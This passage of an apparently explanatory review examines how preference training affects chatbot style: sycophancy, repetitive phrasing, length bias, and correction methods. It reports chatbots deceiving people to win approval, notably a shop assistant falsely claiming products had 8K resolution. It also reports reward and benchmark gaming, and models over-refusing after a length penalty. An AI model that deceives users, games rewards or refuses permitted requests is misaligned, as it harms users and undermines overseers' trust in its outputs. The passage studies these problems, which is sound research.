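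Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and collected a second rating for 71, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust fell between the two ratings in 32 conversations and rose in 8. The drop in trust was the only statistically significant change (p = .045), and it would not remain significant after correcting for the five qualities tested.

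The clarity ratings show how little can be learned from such a small group. They fell in 29 cases and rose in none, which would be overwhelming evidence of a decline if the 71 conversations were independent. But the p-value was .068, presumably because the test accounted for there being only eight people.

Participants' explanations are more informative than the averages. One had told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Another found an AI-written recipe confusing, turned to YouTube for help, and ended up with less food than expected. These participants had noticed errors and gaps rather than grown tired of a style. Being asked twice may also have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated questions made them notice the chatbot's habit of affirming everything. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge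 that the extension may influence what it measures.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether people choose differently when they consider a longer-term aim. They retrained four small open models to give less directive answers to personal questions. Asked whether to do a PhD, such a model might help the user think it through instead of recommending a choice. 198 people compared the new answers with the originals. Those asked simply which they preferred chose the less directive answer 46% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those asked which they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves.

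The gap between the two groups is significant (p = .007), but 53.1% is not significantly different from half (p = .13), so even people told to value their own reasoning did not clearly favour the answers written to encourage it. The experiment shows that the wording of the question can remove a preference, which matters to anyone who collects votes. It doesn't show what people would prefer after living with the advice, because participants chose immediately after reading.

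Some people wish they used chatbots less. Cheng and colleagues analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers and showed them how often they had asked a chatbot for a judgment or a decision. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right, and 4 wanted to use it more. The report they had just read may have influenced their answers.

The team also reanalysed the messages from the three-week sycophancy trial. Participants asked the chatbot to judge or decide for them in 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic version, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. If these requests are a sign of dependence, the challenging chatbot had the same effect as the sycophantic one. The rate didn't grow significantly faster in any group.

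### What a month of use does to preferences

Regular use can change whom people want to talk to, even when researchers don't alter the chatbot's style. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a 28-day trial they ran with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, a human, or both. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

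The shift depended on what people talked about, which the researchers assigned at random.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Daily use of ChatGPT therefore changed people's preferences only when they talked about themselves or were free to do so. People whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were also more likely to choose AI at the end, but those already inclined to confide in it would have given it more feelings to validate. The answers record whom people said they would turn to rather than whom they actually turned to. Fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and many of the others had missed surveys or daily sessions.

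In two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants talked with either an AI or a human stranger for five minutes about an emotional experience. Asked whom they would choose next time, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI picked an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Talking to either kind of partner made people more willing to choose that kind again. Some of the growing preference for chatbots may therefore be familiarity, which would fade if people talked to each other instead.

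Ratings don't always decline with use either. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots drew on personal information about the user. People in every group came to see the chatbot as more competent over the five days, whether or not it personalised its answers.

Another trial hints that warmth can sometimes become more persuasive with use. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), participants tried empathetic, standard and non-empathetic versions of a chatbot that coached them to exercise. On average, they rated the non-empathetic version more useful and were more willing to follow its advice, but their willingness grew more over time with the empathetic version. Using one version may have affected how they judged the next, so both results are uncertain.

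### Beyond a few weeks

No experiment here lasted longer than four weeks, while many people have used chatbots for years. A small loss of satisfaction with friends could grow over a longer period, or disappear as people got used to the chatbot's praise and discounted it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) used two surveys of Character.AI users, about a year apart, and reports that sustained use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and nobody assigned them to use a companion. People whose friendships were already failing may have turned to chatbots more, and the statistical corrections can't fully rule that out.

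The trials also gave people little freedom. Researchers paid participants to return, chose the subject or offered a list, and usually fixed the length of the sessions. At home, people can close the window when a chatbot bores them or stay for hours when it captivates them. Scheduled sessions hide this behavior, which would be good evidence of how people's liking for a style changes with use. The models were also old by the end of 2026. The British trial used one from 2024, and the sycophancy trial used a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

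None of these trials varied length or formatting, and there seems to be no comparable trial that did. This is the largest gap, since these are the features that Arena's style control adjusts for and that reward models have most clearly exaggerated. Results for warmth may not carry over, because padding takes time to read even after readers get used to it. If they learn to skim instead, they could miss a warning in the fourth paragraph, and a rating of how engaging the answer was would not reveal that.

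## Sameness across answers, which a single comparison cannot show

A chatbot's style could also become tiresome because it recurs from one conversation to the next. A careful listener can hear the lost contrast in a heavily limited song in one play, but a reader can't tell from a single good answer that the next hundred will open the same way. If critics are right about this, side-by-side votes would miss the problem however carefully people voted.

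### Why a score for one answer can't charge for repetition

A voter sees one prompt and two answers, and a reward model trained on such votes scores one answer at a time. It therefore can't lower an answer's score for resembling earlier ones. An opening line gets the same score whether the user has never seen it or has seen it 500 times.

Without the KL penalty, training maximises the average score of the model's answers, which is highest when the model always gives the top-scoring answer. If two answers tie for the top score, any mixture of them does as well as either one alone, so training doesn't reward variety.

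Suppose an answer with a certain opening line wins 60% of comparisons against the same answer without it. The line then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the answer's score. Using it in half of all answers raises the average score by about 0.20, and using it in every answer raises the average by 0.41, so the average score is highest when every answer has the line. Someone who asks ten questions a day would then read it about 300 times a month.

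With a KL penalty, the result depends on how often the model used the line before training. At β = 0.1, a model that began half its answers with the line would reach the 98% given in the earlier table. A model that used it in only 1% of answers would rise to about 37%, and the same user would see it about 110 times a month instead of three.

Side-by-side votes can still penalize some repetition. If the prompt includes the earlier conversation, a judge can see the model repeating itself there. Voters also remember what they have read elsewhere and may vote against a line they are sick of. Once enough of them do, its win rate falls below 50% and training makes it rarer. But by then users have already put up with it, and its replacement may become overused too.

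When a model's output narrows to a few responses, researchers call it mode collapse. The online essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that it persists because the typical answer looks better, while the loss of variety is visible only across many answers.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a habit in the company's own models, which from GPT-5.1 onwards mentioned goblins and gremlins in more and more of their metaphors. A single mention was harmless, and OpenAI took months to trace the habit to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin over other answers to the same problem.

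Answers in the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. Mentions also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI later found many in the worked examples for GPT-5.5. The case shows how a reward for single answers can produce a tic that is obvious only across many answers. It is weak evidence about voting, because OpenAI designed the reward for a personality and doesn't say that it came from users' choices.

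### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with GPT-4. They studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on a sample of 100 queries. Each model answered each query 50 times, at settings that encourage variety. The researchers scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same query was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

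Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. The 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight different models on average.

The study doesn't compare the models' answers with answers written by people. Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues warn that these scores only give a sense of the scale. Answers to the same question share a subject, so 50 copywriters describing the same phone case would presumably also score well above 0.2.

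Newer models still repeat themselves, some far more than others. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, up to ten times each, and counted how often the answers to a task began with the same five words. Judging by the scores, the most common opening accounted for about 92% of Mistral Large's answers, 54% of the median model's and 32% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Many of the repeated email openings were ordinary greetings, but removing greetings and headings lowered the scores by less than nine points out of 100.

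Some words that language models are notorious for overusing have become less common. The median model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did before ChatGPT, though "tapestry" rarely comes up in everyday emails anyway.

People now complain about sentences of the form "not X, but Y". *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that five commercial models used the Mandarin version 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. Of 307 classified uses by the models, only 1.3% were defective, while 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, mostly because nothing had raised X or the answer had already ruled it out. The share for people was 33%, based on only 33 uses. A reader who checked a single answer would seldom find anything wrong with the sentence.

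Models share some habits but not others. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that all 20 models tested used the same stock Spanish phrase to mark a turn in a story. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models. Each model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, but "plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of poems by Google's Gemma models and in at most 2% of any other model's. Mistral's small models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". A person tired of one model's habits could therefore avoid some of them by switching models.

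### Raters' liking for the familiar

Scoring answers singly could produce sameness even if people judged every answer perfectly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people also favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. (This is a different team from the one that implanted a taste for lists in a reward model.) They took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated as equally correct, and measured how probable each answer was under a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. They then fitted this formula for an answer's score:

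r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π₀(y|x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the weight people give to typical wording. Without a bias, α would be zero. They estimated it at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum of preference training gives, among equally useful answers,

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β.

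Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so common answers become more common. Suppose a model can end a joke in two equally funny ways and starts out using one twice as often as the other. With α = 0.1, the more common ending's share rises from 67% to 68% at β = 1, to 80% at β = 0.1, and to 98% at β = 0.02. A stronger KL penalty reduces the sharpening but does not eliminate it.

The estimates of α don't fit directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Some of the extra credit may also be deserved, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may well use more conventional wording. People rated each answer in this dataset separately, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about side-by-side votes.

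Reward models may add to the effect by scoring one answer above others that people find similarly good, since training will then make that answer more common. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores followed the human ratings less closely among answers of similar quality.

### What preference training adds

The best test of the causal claim is to measure the same model after each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* with two versions of Olmo 3, using 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. Zhang and colleagues did the same with poems by Tülu 3. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed.

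| Model | Removed by worked examples | Removed by preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 38% | 23% |
| Tülu 3 70B (poems only) | 54% | 22% |

Training on worked examples reduced variety more than preference training did in every case. This fits poorly with the account of Zhang and colleagues, who present bias in preference data as a fundamental cause of the narrowing. But preference training still roughly halved the variety left in Tülu 3 and removed more than a third of what was left in the Instruct model, while the Think model had little left to remove.

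The source of the worked examples probably affects how much variety a model loses. Two other language models wrote all of Think's. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model and then learned from a broader mix of examples, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Models in the GPT family wrote some of that mix, so votes could have had an indirect effect here, as with sycophancy. Learning from each other's output would also help explain why rival companies' models sound alike. GPT also judged some of the pairs in Instruct's preference training, so even the 23% doesn't isolate the effect of human votes.

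Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern for "not X, but Y". It became more common after training on worked examples in all five families of open models they tested, and again after preference training in both families where they could check. Winning answers contained it about 15% more often than losing ones in one of those two families' preference data, and about 27% more often in the other's. Three of five reward models preferred it to the reversed "Y, not X" even where the contrast was unneeded. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that raters like the construction because it sounds confident, but offers no measurements.

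However, ten of the twelve open versions that Peng's team tested used the construction at about half the human rate or less. The heavy use came from commercial models, whose training nobody outside the companies can inspect.

Both teams that measured variety by stage used released models, so they couldn't vary the KL penalty's weight, β, to see how well the penalty limits the loss. If worked examples have already narrowed the starting model's range of answers, the penalty helps keep it narrow. Olmo 3's final stage rewarded answers that passed automatic checks and had no KL penalty. In that stage, Think regained 4% of the base model's variety and Instruct lost another 5%. Versions trained only this way kept 93% of that variety on average, but their stories were no better than the base model's.

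Narrowing isn't inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that some models give answers that are too varied on some datasets.

Story writing is the clearest example of sameness that a single comparison can't show. An AI judge preferred stories by the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge may have been right about every pair, but 16 of the finished models' stories from the same prompt had only about as much variety as 2.6 completely different ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. The Think model's wording became more varied over the same training, so each story could look fresh on its own.

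### Whether users notice or mind

There is little evidence about this, though ChatGPT's users did notice its repeated mentions of goblins. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed public comments up to October 2026. They found complaints about stock phrases and praise for the clearer prose of some new models, but they selected the comments by hand, so they can't say how common either view is.

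People can recognise sameness when researchers show it to them. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study rated pairs of jokes that a model had written on the same topic, and the average was 1.83 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). This doesn't show that the similarity would bother somebody who wanted one joke.

On SlopBench's website, visitors chose the sloppier of two texts. Their choices had no clear relation to the models' measured scores, but there were too few votes to tell whether one exists. Visitors also saw only one text from each model at a time, so, as in preference voting, a single comparison could not show whether a model's answers were similar to one another.

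Two small studies found mixed reactions to repetition. *PAIR* (2026) describes two weeks of use of a chatbot for emotional support. One participant shared less after repetitive advice, another grew more accepting of familiar responses, and average ratings of helpfulness rose. In *Fitting the Message to the Moment* (2025), people who received AI-written messages about stress engaged less when the messages were long or predictably phrased, but some liked the fixed structure because it made the messages easy to understand.

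Users may not tire of stock phrases. Zhang and colleagues attribute typicality bias partly to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something more after encountering it often. If that applies to chatbots, some daily users will grow fonder of a familiar opening, much as people in the four-week trial came to like the cold models more.

### Consistency as a virtue

Many users want a tool to behave the same way every time. A reader finds the key figure in a daily briefing faster if the layout never changes, and a maths tutor should not give different answers to the same problem. Some of the variety that training removes is mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues found that narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety on one coding test, but 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions.

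The defence works well for layout and facts, but less well when people want ideas. Suppose a thousand job applicants each ask a chatbot for a cover letter. Each may be pleased with their letter, and only the employer who reads them all will see that they begin alike. The applicants couldn't prevent this by voting more carefully, or even by using the chatbot for a month before they voted.

Some tasks require varied answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options picked the same one more than 94% of the time.

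Consistency can also make an error look reliable. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of a model's 16 answers gave worse results than taking a single answer, because the models kept repeating the misconception. A user who asks the same question again to check an answer may get the same mistake twice.

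## Corrections: holding style constant and asking for judgments later

Votes on single answers can't penalise repetition across conversations, but researchers have tried to correct other faults in these votes. Some corrections hold style constant, just as loudness matching holds volume constant. Others change when people judge an answer or what they know at the time.

### Taking length out of a benchmark

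In early 2024 many developers measured their chatbots with AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that compared a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge, and as a judge it favoured long answers. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible could raise its win rate against the baseline from 50% to 64%.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a formula similar to the one behind Arena's style control:

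P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + w·tanh(d/s) + q))).

Here m is the model's strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, w is the weight of length, and q adjusts for the prompt's difficulty. Tanh levels off, so an answer three standard deviations longer than the baseline's gets barely more credit for length than one two standard deviations longer. After fitting the weights to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set d to zero and averaged the probabilities over all prompts.

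| Model and measure | Asked to be concise | No instruction | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, ordinary win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, ordinary win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction removed nearly all of what GPT-4 Turbo gained from adding detail. Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher when asked for detail than when asked to be concise, though some of that gain may be deserved, since detailed answers can contain more information. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a tuned Llama 3 model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

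Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although this increase could be due to chance (p = .07). Arena's scores still reflected any preference its voters had for longer answers. If the increase is real, it suggests that the AI judge had favored length more than the voters did.

The models that lost the most places were open ones trained with RLHF, while commercial models, which often wrote shorter answers, mostly gained. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with developers of open models having exploited the benchmark's bias. If they did, this would be a small example of the competition critics describe, though with an automatic judge instead of human voters.

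The corrected score created a new way to cheat. A developer could keep only the answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the model's losses to the short answers and predict that it would do very well at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. The trick resembles adding a long, quiet introduction to a song to lower its measured loudness.

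### Taking length out of the reward

A corrected benchmark doesn't change how a model writes unless developers respond to it. A more direct method is to subtract a length penalty from the reward during training:

corrected reward = r(x,y) − α · L(y),

where L(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and α is the charge for each one. The correction for sycophancy described earlier works in much the same way, with a charge for endorsing a false belief. A length penalty is easy to apply, but it charges as much for an important exception as for the same amount of padding.

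In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the preference for length from the reward model instead. Their reward model gives each answer two scores and learns to predict people's votes from their sum. Extra terms in training push one score to follow length as closely as possible and the other to have no correlation with it. The developer then discards the length score and trains the language model on the other, which should reflect quality.

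The correlation between reward and length almost disappeared, with one rank measure falling from 0.42 to 0.01. The reward model still agreed with 69% of people's votes, compared with 70% for an ordinary one. Eight students compared answers of similar length and preferred those from models trained this way to those from models trained with a length penalty.

The corrected reward model still favored longer answers. It agreed with 82% of votes for the longer answer but only 45% of votes for the shorter one. People had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, which implies that the corrected model chose it in about 73%, down from about 78% for the ordinary one. This is probably because the researchers removed the correlation across answers to different prompts, while each vote compares two answers to the same prompt.

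Developers can also change the data a model learns from before any preference training. DatologyAI, a data-curation company, reports in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) that it trained small models on selected examples of concise, correct answers to questions about images. Its four-billion-parameter model averaged about 30 tokens per answer and got 69.1% right. A Qwen model of the same size averaged 1,284 tokens and got 70.4% right. These questions had checkable answers, so the result is weak evidence of what people want from a conversation. But worked examples seem to contribute more than votes do to sycophancy and sameness in some open models, so changing the examples may be a promising way to correct style too.

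### What a length penalty did to a small Llama model

Removing one bias can make another problem worse, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They tested this by training a three-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and trained four models at each setting. The models then answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA, for which they also stated the probability that their answer was right.

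| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of ordinary answers | 192 tokens | 204 tokens | 188 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

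The penalty shortened answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but at the higher setting, the models got far more of the open questions wrong, became slightly more confident, and were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty had succeeded. None of these problems occurred in the runs without a penalty, so RLHF alone didn't cause them.

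Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, and that reward models tend to favour confident wording anyway. This may explain why stated confidence rose, though they did not test it directly. It doesn't obviously explain why the models became less accurate. "Overconfident" is a fair description of these models, but mainly because their accuracy fell. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence.

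The penalty may also have been too strong. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little excess to remove. The penalty of 4 brought length back to roughly where it had started, and its effect on accuracy was unclear. The serious damage came from the penalty of 8, which pushed answers well below their original length. The four models trained at that setting probably differed a lot, since the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, much wider than chance would produce with 1,000 questions per model. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do hidden harm, but a weaker one might be harmless.

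The side effect may differ between models. The researchers cite a test by Miao and others in which models trained with a similar penalty refused too many requests, which is almost the opposite of overconfidence. Shortening answers might also encourage flattery, since tactful disagreement takes more words. Eight models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the Llama experiment, though, the penalty did not significantly change how often the models gave up an answer when a user objected.

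### Why a fix can pass its test and still fail

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Training then uses it to change how a language model writes, so its effect on answers outside that set is what matters.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that this kind of check cannot, in general, distinguish a successful fix from a harmful one. Their proof uses a simple case with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the fix removes length from it. In the collection used for checking, the features are unrelated to one another, so the fix seems to remove length and leave everything else alone. With the formula for the optimum of preference training, removing length changes the average of any other feature by

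−Cov(length, feature) / β,

where the covariance is over the answers of the starting model, not those in the collection. The table gives four starting models, with β = 1 and a variance of 1 for each feature.

| The starting model's longer answers tend to be | Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
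| Worse | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Worse and more confident | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Slightly better and more confident | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Better | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The same correction improves two of these models and damages the other two, yet any test on the fixed collection gives the same result for all four. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would knowing the true quality of every answer in the collection. The missing information is how length correlates with other features in the model to be trained.

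Despite the theorem, a developer who knows β can estimate the outcome if the collection consists of the starting model's own answers. She does this by reweighting those answers, though the estimate is unreliable if training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives. The researchers also proved that measuring quality and the other features in the tuned model's answers is enough to tell the cases apart, which is almost true by definition. Their term "substitution" covers any change in another undesirable feature, so they would count the fall in confidence in the third row as substitution, although no new bias has replaced the old one.

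Tests on fixed data can still be useful. The paper cites an experiment by Wen and others with ten reward models of varying quality, in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a correlation of 0.61 with how well models performed after reinforcement learning. That is high enough to reject a poor reward model, but not to show that a correction worked.

The researchers also tested two published corrections for length by having reward models pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt. The first, by Huang and others, estimates how the reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. When all prompts were pooled, this reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model chooses among answers to the same prompt, and there the method overcorrected. On general prompts, all four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this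 bias was stronger than the original one, whether that had been towards long or short answers. With one reward model, the share of correct answers to school maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Fein and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, developed the second correction. They compare a reward model's internal activity on long and short correct answers to the same question, and take the average difference as the direction that represents length. They then remove that direction from the activity before the model calculates its score. This brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models on general prompts, and improved the selected answers for four of them. The gains were small, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% against the uncorrected choices, but the results show that a correction can remove much of a length bias without lowering overall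 quality.

### What 30 published fixes reported

Lamparth and colleagues also examined 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and concluded that none reported enough evidence to show that a fix worked without side effects. Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in the team's own tests described above. Another 12 reported better quality in the tuned or selected answers, but not what happened to a stated set of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure whether quality improved in such answers.

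Some of the other 25 fixes probably worked well. The researchers' standard is demanding because it requires a list of every undesirable feature that might change. But nobody in the survey had measured confidence in the tuned model's answers, so they would all have missed the side effect in the Llama experiment.

The tests the researchers recommend take fairly few resources. A developer should use the corrected reward model to choose the best of several answers, or run a short round of training with it, and then measure the quality of the results. She should also track at least their length, confidence and sycophancy, regardless of which one she was trying to correct. She should repeat this with two starting models from different families, since a fix may help one and harm the other, and report the spread of the reward scores before and after the fix, because their scale affects how strongly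 the KL penalty acts. Passing these tests would rule out side effects only among the features she measured.

### Why loudness is easier to match

Engineers can match the loudness of two recordings because they agree on how to measure it, and turning a recording down doesn't change its notes or words. A streaming service can therefore match loudness at playback without altering the recording or needing the record label's cooperation. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is a leaderboard that corrects its scores for style, which doesn't change the answers themselves.

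Length is easy to measure by counting tokens, but shortening an answer usually removes content. There is no agreed measure of flattery or warmth. Researchers usually have another language model score them, and that model has its own biases. The right amount also depends on the situation, since encouragement may be welcome to a nervous student but harmful to someone with a dangerous plan.

Fein and colleagues found that removing a single direction inside reward models reduced biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of the answers. It did not work well for sycophancy or for the preference for particular models' writing styles, which seem to depend on context in more complicated ways. So flattery, which worries critics more than easily counted features such as length, is also harder to correct.

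A language model also adapts to a correction during training, whereas a finished record stays the same when a streaming service adjusts its volume. If a reward model stops rewarding length, the language model may learn to produce something else that is still rewarded. Record labels can adapt too, and some engineers think that a constantly loud song still stands out after volume matching. But labels take years to adapt, while a language model can do so in a few hundred training steps.

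### Judging after seeing the consequences

Developers could give people better information before they judge, instead of adjusting for style. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates advice straight away is partly predicting how it will turn out, and that a chatbot can influence the prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. They propose simulating what happens after the conversation and showing the judge the outcome before asking for a rating.

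In their main test, a chatbot advised customers in an online shop. It could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask. A larger language model played the customers, decided what to buy and chose the better of two conversations. In ordinary training, the larger model judged straight after the conversation, and in the new method it first learned whether the product met the customer's needs. The researchers scored the real outcome as −1 if the customer bought something unsuitable and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option.

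With immediate judgments, satisfaction rose throughout training while real outcomes got worse, ending below zero on average. One customer needed a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. The chatbot trained on immediate judgments claimed that two did, while the one trained with simulated outcomes told the customer that none did.

The researchers then had 200 people each use one of the two chatbots. The participants had a fixed requirement, read prewritten replies, and rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable.

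| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share regretting their decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, which strongly supports the claim that early approval can conceal harm. Both training methods compared pairs of conversations, so the problem was whether the judge knew how things turned out, not the format of the vote.

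The shop suited the method unusually well because it had a table of correct facts and the outcome was clear as soon as the customer bought something. No simulator can show as reliably whether a person should leave a job. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating a product's merits, because the simulator doesn't rely on what the chatbot told the customer. That removes one reason to mislead, but a chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. The method also wouldn't detect gradual effects, such as the lower satisfaction with friends in the three-week sycophancy trial, unless somebody had already built them into the simulation.

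### Tuning a model to each person

A model that learns each person's preferences might serve people with minority tastes better than one trained on everyone's votes. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' answers in 2023. Two years later, they talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which.

The base version was the model as Meta released it. A second version had further preference training on the pooled 2023 ratings of all participants. The personalised version had the same kind of training but also learned a short numerical code for each person, which it used when replying to them. The fourth version had a written description of the person in its instructions. Participants sent an opening message, saw all four replies and picked a favourite.

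| Version | Chosen first | Later rating, compared with the base version (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Training on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base version | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Further training clearly helped, but personalising it added little. According to the model fitted to people's first choices, the personalised version would beat the one trained on everyone's ratings about 53% of the time, a lead that was borderline statistically significant. Fradkin's team had estimated that choosing among ten models' answers according to a person's tastes would win 65% of comparisons with the best single model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the 53% comes from people actually using a personalised model. A larger model or more ratings from each person might give better results.

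Personalisation doesn't solve the problem of quick judgments either, because a model that learns one person's quick reactions may only learn which kind of flattery that person likes. The two newly trained versions wrote longer replies than the others, even though the 2023 researchers had told the original chatbots to stay under 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't distort the ratings. The new versions also scored about half a point higher for sycophancy and 0.6 higher for relationship-seeking on ten-point scales. Participants rewarded both traits, although they rewarded specific, concrete content more.

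When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. But adding a description of the person to the model's instructions made the model less popular than the base version, largely because its replies were shorter.

The study also tested simulated raters, which many researchers use because they cost less than human raters. GPT-4o played each participant, held its own conversations and ranked the four versions. It reproduced the overall order, but its favourite matched the real person's only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated raters may be adequate for comparing whole models, but they are a poor guide to what a particular person wants.

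### Waiting for the real outcome

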